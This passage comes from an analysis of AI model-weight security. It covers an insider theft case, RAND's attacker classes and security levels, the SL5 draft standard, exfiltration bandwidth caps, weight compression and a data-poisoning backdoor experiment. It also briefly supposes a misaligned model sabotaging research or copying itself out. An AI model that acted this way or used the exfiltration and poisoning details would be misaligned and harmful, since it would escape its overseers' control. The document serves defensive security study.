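Need-to-know access limits each employee to the information their work requires. Google already restricted access this way, and Ding was among the employees it authorized. Dividing the information more narrowly might still have reduced the damage. An engineer who wrote GPU software may not have needed the internal specifications of Google's TPUs, although someone managing work across both kinds of chip might have had good reason to read them.

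Narrow compartments slow research because researchers often solve a problem with a method from another team. And if only one team knows that an idea has failed, another may spend weeks and a good deal of computing time trying it again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity at levels 4 and 5 to be sharper for insights than for weights. A researcher can use a model through a controlled interface without handling its weights, but can't improve on a method without knowing it.

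**Logging** records who opens, copies and sends files. Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft afterwards, so the weakness was in how the company used them. An automated review could flag employees who copy text from hundreds of sensitive documents into a notes application, or who regularly send files to private accounts.

Such a review would also flag honest people. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing, and a monitoring tool detects four of them but wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 54 people, 50 of them innocent. Investigators would have to examine them all without treating them as thieves, and employees who know about the monitoring may become reluctant to read outside their own field. Logging also can't record what an employee tells someone in person outside work.

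Vetting at the time of hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, since prosecutors date his first upload to three years after he joined. Continuing checks would have had a better chance. Rongshu's chief executive told investors in April 2023 that Ding was the company's chief technology officer, and Ding pitched Zhisuan in public that November. A search for undisclosed jobs and shareholdings might have found his ties to either company. But a developer that runs such searches has to examine its employees' finances and private lives, which many people would resent and some would leave to avoid.

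**Exit checks** take place when an employee resigns or comes under suspicion. Google had two reasons to run one in December 2023. The first came when it caught Ding's new uploads, but it interviewed him and accepted his signed statement. A search of his full transfer history that day would have uncovered the earlier thefts before he downloaded the files to his own computer. The second was his resignation on 26 December. Google searched within three days, although news of the Beijing conference prompted the search.

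Exit checks are the least disruptive of these measures because they affect only people who are leaving or already under investigation. However, they cannot stop departing researchers from taking what they remember. Courts in California, where Google is based, generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar former employees from working for a competitor. A rival can therefore gain a great deal of knowledge by hiring a developer's researchers, and the developer's main remedy is to pay them enough to stay.

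### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

American developers depend on engineers and researchers born abroad, many of them in China. Ding is a Chinese national who came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021. After a case like his, employers may be tempted to treat national origin as a warning sign. Vetting to government standards could also disadvantage foreign staff, because American security clearances are normally open only to citizens and export rules can restrict what foreign staff may work on.

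The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of investigations into economic espionage, in 2022, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused the programme of casting suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. The same concern arose in Ding's case. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. He nevertheless let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

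Suspicion also weakens security. A researcher who expects unfair treatment has less reason to report an approach from a foreign official or pressure on relatives abroad, and more reason to take a job elsewhere. If that job is in China, the researcher brings along the knowledge the developer was trying to protect.

Checks on conduct avoid much of this problem. Ding's undisclosed jobs and private uploads would have been just as suspicious in an engineer born in California. Such checks work less well against a trained agent who has no second job and takes only what he or she can memorize. Against such an agent, a developer has to rely more on background investigations and strict limits on what each employee can access, the measures that burden honest staff the most.

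## RAND's five security levels

The checks that might have caught Linwei Ding would do little against an intelligence service with hundreds of staff and years to work. Developers and officials therefore need a way to state which attackers a set of defences should stop, and they now commonly use a scale from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and defines a security level to match each class. It deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and does not cover sabotage.

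### How the authors reached their judgements

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people and read government guidance, academic papers and reports on past attacks. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and six were government specialists in information security. The others were security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

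RAND listed a method of attack if it found a real case, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely. It included a few methods because several experts testified that states had used them in secret.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave opinions without numbers, so each published score is roughly the middle of the opinions given. RAND set aside an expert's view only when known cases contradicted it.

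The researchers used these scores to help decide which protections belong at each level. They generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with the method it guards against. They then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues group the 38 vectors into nine categories. The table gives one of their examples for each category, and most of these examples come from outside AI.

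| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hackers got into the password manager LastPass through media software on an employee's own computer, which lacked a two-year-old security fix |
| Compromising passwords and keys | 4 | Hackers entered Dropbox in 2012 with an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Intruders at DigiNotar, which issued website certificates, forged some and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
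| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with excessive permissions |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers outside a room recovered decryption keys from a computer's electrical emissions, using $3,000 of equipment |
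| Physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on a London bank's computers |
| Supply chain | 3 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought a Swiss maker of cipher machines and read the secrets of dozens of countries |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen from a forgotten backup. Some attack tools are also cheap. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs about $180.

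Recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume, because the recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for. A foreign agent who meets an employee worried about the pace of AI can pretend to be working to slow it down. The employee might then agree to help, even if they would never knowingly help a foreign state.

Distillation is on the list because RAND counts mimicking a model as an attack, as well as stealing its files. RAND gave criminal groups and industrial spies a 20 to 40 per cent chance of succeeding at distillation, and warned that the nature of the attack could change quickly. American developers and agencies have since alleged distillation campaigns, which suggest that at least partial copying is easier than that estimate implied.

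### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues classify operations rather than attackers, because the same state can mount both cheap attacks and enormous ones. They call the classes operational capacities and number them OC1 to OC5. An operation belongs to a class if it roughly matches what the people listed for that class in the table could do with the time and money shown.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
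|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
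| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

Insiders such as Ding may have little money or hacking skill, but they belong in OC3 because their jobs give them access that an outside group would have to work for. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because stopping either takes about the same investment, though some of the measures differ.

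The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The leading developer therefore has to judge whether a rival state would rank the developer's model among the few things it most wants to steal. A state is more likely to do so if it fears that the developer's lead could prove decisive.

Most of the analysis assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Nevo and colleagues point out that a developer has a much harder task if its own government is willing to use hacking or force domestically.

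### How the odds change between criminals and states

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. Three rows of the table, converted into those ranges, show how much a state's resources matter.

| Attack vector | Criminal group or insider (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
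| Having a large stock of zero-days | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a trained agent among job candidates | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

The odds for bribery hardly change, since a criminal can offer money as easily as a spy can. A state has the greatest advantage in attacks that need long preparation. It can train agents years before it chooses a target, because many companies hire for similar qualities.

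A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A single zero-day sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million, which a criminal group can sometimes afford. A state may get them in bulk. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the maker. Several layers of defence may hold against an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 may be able to break every layer and disable the monitoring software.

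For nine of the 38 attack vectors in the full table, criminals have at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding and states have a better one. Nevo and colleagues put the number at eight in their text and about a dozen in their summary. The nine include armed break-ins, secretly weakened encryption products, and investments that give the attacker influence over the company.

The percentages give the chance that an attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, assuming that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. They are not the chance of stealing a model, which may take several steps. If three steps each have a 70 per cent chance of success and are independent of one another, all three will succeed only about a third of the time. But a persistent attacker can also try again, and an attack with a 30 per cent chance of success will work at least once in three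 independent attempts about two-thirds of the time.

### What each level requires

RAND (2024) defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, then lists the measures experts think a system needs to reach it. Each level includes everything required at the levels below.

**SL1** should stop amateurs (OC1). Employees can access only what their role requires, and they log in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from an app. The company encrypts the weights, records who opens them and installs most software updates within two weeks. At this level, the company is better off buying standard security products than building its own, which would probably introduce new flaws.

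**SL2** should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target (OC2). The company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. Staff who handle them must use a physical security key, which is much harder to trick out of someone than a code. An outside firm tries to break in before the company considers the system secure, and a response team is on call day and night. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

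**SL3** should stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). RAND tells the company to assume that an attacker already has some access. The company runs background checks on all employees and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Two independent layers of defence must each hold even if the other fails completely. RAND also suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights.

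The main change for researchers at SL3 is that even those with permission to use the weights can't read them directly. Researchers may work in a room with no outside connections, or through software that limits what comes out. RAND's example is a server that runs any code a researcher likes but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up half a terabyte, so a thief would need more than 140 years to copy it that way.

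RAND also suggests giving approved researchers an allowance of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 40 years to take the same compressed model. If the developer capped the number of accounts at 50, as in RAND's example, 50 researchers acting together could take it in ten months. RAND advises developers to set their limits as though the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a partial or compressed copy may still be useful to a thief.

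**SL4** should stop most standard operations by the leading states (OC4). The company no longer trusts ordinary hardware or software at critical points. It keeps weights on physically separate equipment, removes microphones, cameras and wireless parts, and bans personal devices nearby. It occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets investors. Where possible, it uses confidential computing, in which the chip protects data while processing it. RAND expects SL4 to require four independent layers of defence and much larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity.

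At SL4 the hardware also limits how much data can leave the protected equipment, for instance to five per cent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 800 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, which is enough for a few dozen conversations at once. Such a limit would ruin a commercial service if it applied to a whole data centre. A developer could apply it to each server separately, but then an attacker who controlled 20 servers could steal the whole model in a year by taking a different twentieth from each. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling.

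RAND says a system at each of the lower levels "can likely" stop the matching attackers, but one at **SL5** only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. Apart from copies in use by customers, the weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may work near them unsupervised. Trusted suppliers or the company itself must make the hardware and software, and executives must receive personal protection. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary technology still had to be developed, which might take five years.

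The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details of SL3, and much more deeply about the levels meant to resist states. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a sharp reduction was unnecessary or impossible.

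### Where developers stand

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed urgent steps that leading developers had not yet fully taken, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and running a programme against insider threats. They thought most of the steps were feasible within about a year, and several are requirements of SL2 or SL3.

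Later estimates are consistent with gradual progress from there. A 2025 paper estimated that no company met SL3, and one researcher placed the leading developers between SL2 and SL3. Neither estimate is an audit, and outsiders can't see most of what matters, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether an old copy is still on a research server.

RAND found in 2024 that AI companies' safety policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter standard, ASL-3, to its most capable model. The standard was meant to protect the weights from criminal groups and most insiders, but not from the most sophisticated insiders or from states that target the company specifically. This is slightly less protection than RAND's SL3, which covers a senior researcher who turns against the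 company.

Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels. The February 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help attackers with weapons or hacking, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The higher levels would therefore apply just as a model became most valuable to a rival. A developer that waited until then to start work on the required security might be years late, because some of the measures require changes to data centres.

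The leading developers appear to be well below the protection they would need against a determined state, judging by both these commitments and the outside estimates. A company may have done more than it discloses, because publishing details of its defences would help attackers, or less than it promised, which outsiders would have trouble detecting.

### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no later case appears to have been publicly confirmed. However, RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Weights from Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, and a model by the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Meta had already given the weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had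 also shared its weights with others, so neither leak shows that an attacker can break into a developer's own servers.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders often remain undetected for years, and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it. A state that stole a model would also want to hide the theft so that the developer didn't fix the weakness it had exploited.

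Developers can be slow to notice serious activity even on their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to realise that its AI agents had probably broken into another company, and by then the victim had already announced the attack.

The record is more informative about criminals. A crime syndicate that stole a leading model would probably try to sell it, use it for extortion or put it online, and any of these would be hard to hide. The absence of such cases suggests that syndicates have either failed or not tried very hard.

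### Judgement or measurement?

Critics can object that the scale is based on opinion, since no one has built a system to each benchmark and tested it against the matching attackers. The scores come from experts who mostly commented on a few vectors each, and they disagreed most about the levels that matter most to a leading developer. A company could also install every item on the SL3 list, misconfigure half of them and still claim to be at SL3. RAND warns that a prescriptive framework can lead a company to focus on a fixed list instead of its particular needs.

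RAND replies that the benchmarks give developers and officials common terms and a rough idea of what resisting each attacker would take, and that they are not a standard or a test of compliance. A full experiment is also impossible at the top of the scale, because no developer can hire 1,000 of a state's best specialists for several years to test its defences. Developers must therefore rely on either the judgement of many experts or that of a single company's security team, which has an interest in the result.

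RAND requires partial tests. At SL3, an elite outside team gets employee credentials and the system's design, then attacks each layer of defence separately. If any layer breaks, the whole system fails the test. Such a test can prove that a company is weaker than it claims, but not that it would withstand a better-funded attacker, so the scale is more reliable for finding gaps than for certifying strength. For example, a company is almost certainly not at SL3 if it has no insider programme and hundreds of people can copy its weights.

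The scores have become dated since 2024. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with people at hacking tasks. RAND's classes can still describe novices who use such agents, because they compare an operation to the work of a certain number of skilled people, whoever or whatever does that work. But an amateur with a good agent may now belong in OC2 or higher, so a developer at a given security level would face more attackers able to defeat its defenses. Sperisen and colleagues argue that agents have become too capable for the simple settings used to test them, and that future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Until researchers run such tests, it will be hard to say how far each kind of attacker has moved up the scale.

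## Building to the highest level: the SL5 standard

RAND's benchmarks for SL5 are too general for an engineer to build from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a more detailed specification. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) lists national security leaders and staff of AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers among the participants.

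The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

### The attackers and the assets

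The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It also assumes that the developer is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. This matters because the network they describe has no connection to the outside world, so it can't serve the public.

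The developer has to keep four kinds of asset secret, unaltered and available for use. The first is "covered models", meaning those the developer itself decides are capable enough to need SL5. The others are research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into the models, and the models' outputs, which a rival could use for distillation.

The model itself might also be an attacker. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could sabotage research or try to copy itself outside the developer's systems. Many defences against states would also help against this, but the standard's first draft has no measures specifically for it.

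### An overlay on the federal catalogue

The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that high-security organisations already use. Each control is a general requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to approve any action the organisation considers sensitive. The SL5 overlay applies this control to operations on covered models and their encryption keys. For any operation on weights, one of the two people must hold the highest internal clearance.

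The first draft covers 43 controls in ten families.

| Control family | Controls | An example from the SL5 overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |
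| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Every entrance has two interlocking doors |
| Programme management | 1 | Monitoring of staff increases with their access |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts specify the security features of AI chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inspectors X-ray critical components |
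| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips refuse to run unsigned code |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalogue and estimates that a company could introduce them in 6 to 12 months. The SL5 list is shorter only because the first draft is limited to measures that take years to prepare. The full standard will add most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks, including one that the US Defense Department uses for classified systems.

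The central measure is the **Weight Enclave**, a sealed-off part of the protected network that holds the covered weights and the machines that need to read them. All code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. Researchers, and AI models doing research, can still run untested code elsewhere on the protected network. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives.

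Inside an enclave, the **AI chips must protect their data even from the servers that contain them**. In an ordinary machine, someone who takes over the main processor may be able to read the data the AI chip is processing. An SL5 chip would control access to its own memory, decrypt data only internally and encrypt the results before releasing them, so a hacker in full control of the server would see only encrypted data. An intruder might still combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current chips can't prevent this.

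Two encryption devices in series protect traffic between sites. They must come from different manufacturers so that a flaw or hidden backdoor in one doesn't expose the data. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state.

**Two-person access** applies wherever someone could reach protected information. Only staff with the highest of the five internal clearances may enter these areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment suppliers, needs a continuous escort.

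### Why the preparation takes years

The protected areas follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier against sound, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and shielding must stop radio signals from escaping. A developer has to plan for this before construction, because adding shielding later would mean rebuilding much of the data centre.

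The deadline is even stricter for chips. A manufacturer must include security features before it sends the final design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them after the chips go on sale has to wait for a later generation. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet the draft's requirements because their memory protection relies on the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't cover physical attacks.

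Vetting people also takes time, and a company can't do it as thoroughly as a government. The draft proposes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the American government's background form but checked only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Staff should be monitored after they are vetted, but privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit this. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to apply equivalent checks to foreign citizens.

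Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* for starting early, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to establish, while models improve in months. Part of the work may be closer to feasible than it seemed when RAND (2024) described some measures against the most capable states as not yet feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders can already construct SL5 facilities from proven technology if those facilities only run trained models. That conclusion does not extend to training, because training needs more data, more people and more frequent software changes.

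### Limiting the data that leaves

A cap on outgoing data limits theft even if an intruder gets around the other defences unnoticed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever the method. The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

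A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabyte per second, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the model first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter, about one seventh of its size at one byte per parameter, with little loss on a general knowledge test. The table applies the same reduction to the trillion-parameter model.

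| Speed of outgoing data | Full model | Compressed to one seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1.7 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 5.4 months |

The experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model several hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress even further, but they inferred this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. A thief would also need to retrain the compressed copy to restore its performance, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

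A patient thief can wait out a slow connection, but the defender hopes that a longer theft gives more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability of detection each day. If that probability is one per cent and a cap on the connection's speed stretches the theft to a year, the thief has less than a 3 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. Compressing the stolen data to one seventh of its size cuts the theft to 52 days and raises that chance to about 59 per cent. The defender can restore the original odds by making the cap seven times tighter, but this also limits honest users, who share the connection.

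Developers can reduce the harm to users in several ways. Text compresses well, usually better than weights, so a data centre can send compressed answers under a tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model could send only a few bits of guidance to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answer. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own.

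Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 standard (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). That standard is not meant to stop a determined state, so it doesn't show how well a cap would work against one. A network cap also can't stop a thief from carrying out a drive, which is one reason for the two-person rule. Algorithmic insights take up too little data for a cap to protect them, as the size of Ding's files shows.

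### Tampering without theft

A state may prefer to corrupt a rival's model rather than steal it. It might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates, and wait years to use it. A cap on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the attack arrives with the data, software and equipment that a developer brings in.

**Poisoned data** is the route researchers have tested most directly. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment to find out how much poisoned data an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary page, then had a trigger phrase followed by random words, to make the model produce gibberish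 whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every version three times, making 72 models.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The number needed stayed roughly constant even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have meant over 20 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model. For that model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text, and anyone could write that many and put them online.

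The experiment's largest model was far smaller than a leading commercial one, and the pattern may not hold for larger models. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. An attacker who wanted a model to insert security flaws into software, or to help with dangerous requests, might need many more documents. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering.

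The SL5 draft requires all outside data to be held in a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that nobody knows whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. The October result makes this weakness more serious, because a filter that removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents would still let through 250 out of 25,000.

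**Altered training code** can have the same effect without any suspicious documents. For example, during reinforcement learning, a small change to the program that scores a model's answers could reward a habit the developer doesn't want. Signed code and approval by two people make such a change harder to introduce, but they work only if the reviewers notice the change. The draft warns that attackers may write code to deceive the AI systems that now help with reviews.

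**Compromised hardware** could undo every other protection. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can build in a backdoor beneath the software meant to check it. The draft standard calls for X-rays, electrical tests and trials of a sample of chips before the developer accepts a delivery, though sampling may miss a few altered chips. It also asks for a choice of suppliers where feasible, but few companies make leading AI chips.

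### A sealed module for the weights

Even a good enclave depends on many layers of software, any of which may contain a flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure weight module" that would remove most of these layers. The module is a tamper-resistant unit containing both the weights and the chip that runs the model. It receives requests and returns answers, and its hardware has no command for copying the weights.

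The module would store the weights in memory that the developer can write only once. Fixed circuits would connect this memory to a separate area for inputs, calculations and answers, without letting the weights pass across. A second monitor would check that the chip performs only permitted operations. If someone tried to open the module, it would erase its secrets. Before loading a model, the owner could request cryptographic proof from the module that it is genuine and correctly configured.

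Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices like this, but those devices do fairly simple calculations. A weight module has to hold the equivalent of a full AI chip. Leading firms estimate that making it resistant to a state's physical attacks would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years away. They suggest it should slow the model by less than 10 per cent.

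The module would not stop distillation, and it would do little for a model still in training, whose weights change constantly. The module's owner would also have to decide who holds the encryption keys, since whoever controls them could become a new target. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among their priorities for AI security, but did not place it among the ten most cost-effective.

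### The security sprint

Companies may never build to SL5 on their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives two reasons. First, a developer bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model. For example, a backdoor that an enemy saves for wartime does the company no harm in peacetime. Second, a developer that spends heavily on security risks falling behind competitors that don't.

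IFP therefore proposes a two-to-three-year national security sprint led by the White House. The government would pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware, map the supply chain, help vet staff and share intelligence about threats. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to harden existing software. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the most important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state, including exploiting undisclosed software flaws and physically breaking in.

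The data centres would be built in stages. After a feasibility study, the government would back small pilot sites that run trained models but do not train large new ones. A developer that discovered a model was dangerous only after training it could move it to one of these sites. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

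IFP responds to the worry about slower progress by arguing that the sprint would let the government and industry develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This argument is persuasive for research and pilot sites. It is weaker for a full-scale data centre, because someone has to pay tens of billions for a building whose restrictions may make it poorly suited to ordinary work.

### What the protection costs

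The first drawback is **slower research**. Researchers couldn't experiment freely inside an enclave, and everyone in the protected areas would have to work without wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible, since people would have to carry drives between the sites to transfer large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries as one speculative way around this.

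They don't estimate the total slowdown. If it were 10 per cent, a developer would lose about five weeks of progress a year. A lead of about seven months over Chinese developers would then be gone in roughly six years, while a single successful theft could remove most of it at once. A lead of only seven weeks over an American competitor would be gone in about 16 months. The slowdown is therefore easier to justify for the country than for the company, which supports IFP's argument that the market will provide too little security.

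Postponing the work may increase the burden on engineers. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to developers' security chiefs, recommends trying new controls on engineers early and improving the controls in response to complaints. If a company waits until the danger is urgent, it will have to impose whatever it can put together quickly.

The second cost is **fewer customers**. A developer can't sell a model over the internet from a network with no outside connections. It could put a copy on less secure machines, but then an attacker would target that copy. It could sell a weaker model and keep the best one, but it would lose revenue that pays for the chips. RAND recommends its secure data centres for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for most other work.

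**Dependence on government** may be the hardest drawback to reverse. The government can vet staff better than a developer can, and it has stronger encryption devices that it makes available only to its own agencies and contractors. A developer that needs these things is less able to refuse the government's other requests. If the government owns the building and clears the staff, it can also decide who works there.

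### Can any defence hold against a state?

Pessimists argue that a state willing to spend years and a billion dollars will get in, because it needs only one weakness among all the chips, suppliers and employees the defender has to protect. The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant was isolated from the internet. Edward Snowden had passed government vetting before he took a huge number of files from the NSA in 2013. A private company starts with less security experience than either organization had.

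The evidence from SL5's supporters doesn't refute this. They claim only that the level could "plausibly" stop such operations, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that no commercial service can fully imitate the strongest attackers in a test. The supporters are also a fairly small group. People who wrote RAND's 2024 report also contributed to both *AI Security Priorities* and the IFP proposal. Three of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations. They disclosed the conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work.

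A defence can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Even the leading states can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so a developer that forces an attacker to use one has kept out everyone who can't mount an operation of that kind. Delay also makes a stolen model less valuable. If stealing a model takes a year and followers catch up unaided in seven months, the thief gets a model it could already have built.

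This reply is strong for weights, which are bulky and soon out of date. It is weaker for algorithmic insights, since someone may be able to pass on a useful method in one conversation. It is weaker still for tampering, because a single poisoned batch of data can do lasting harm if nobody finds it. If AI greatly accelerates research, a delay of a few months could be far more valuable to the defender, but a rival would also have more reason to spend whatever it takes. A state that concludes it can't steal the leading model in time may decide to damage the project instead.

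## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

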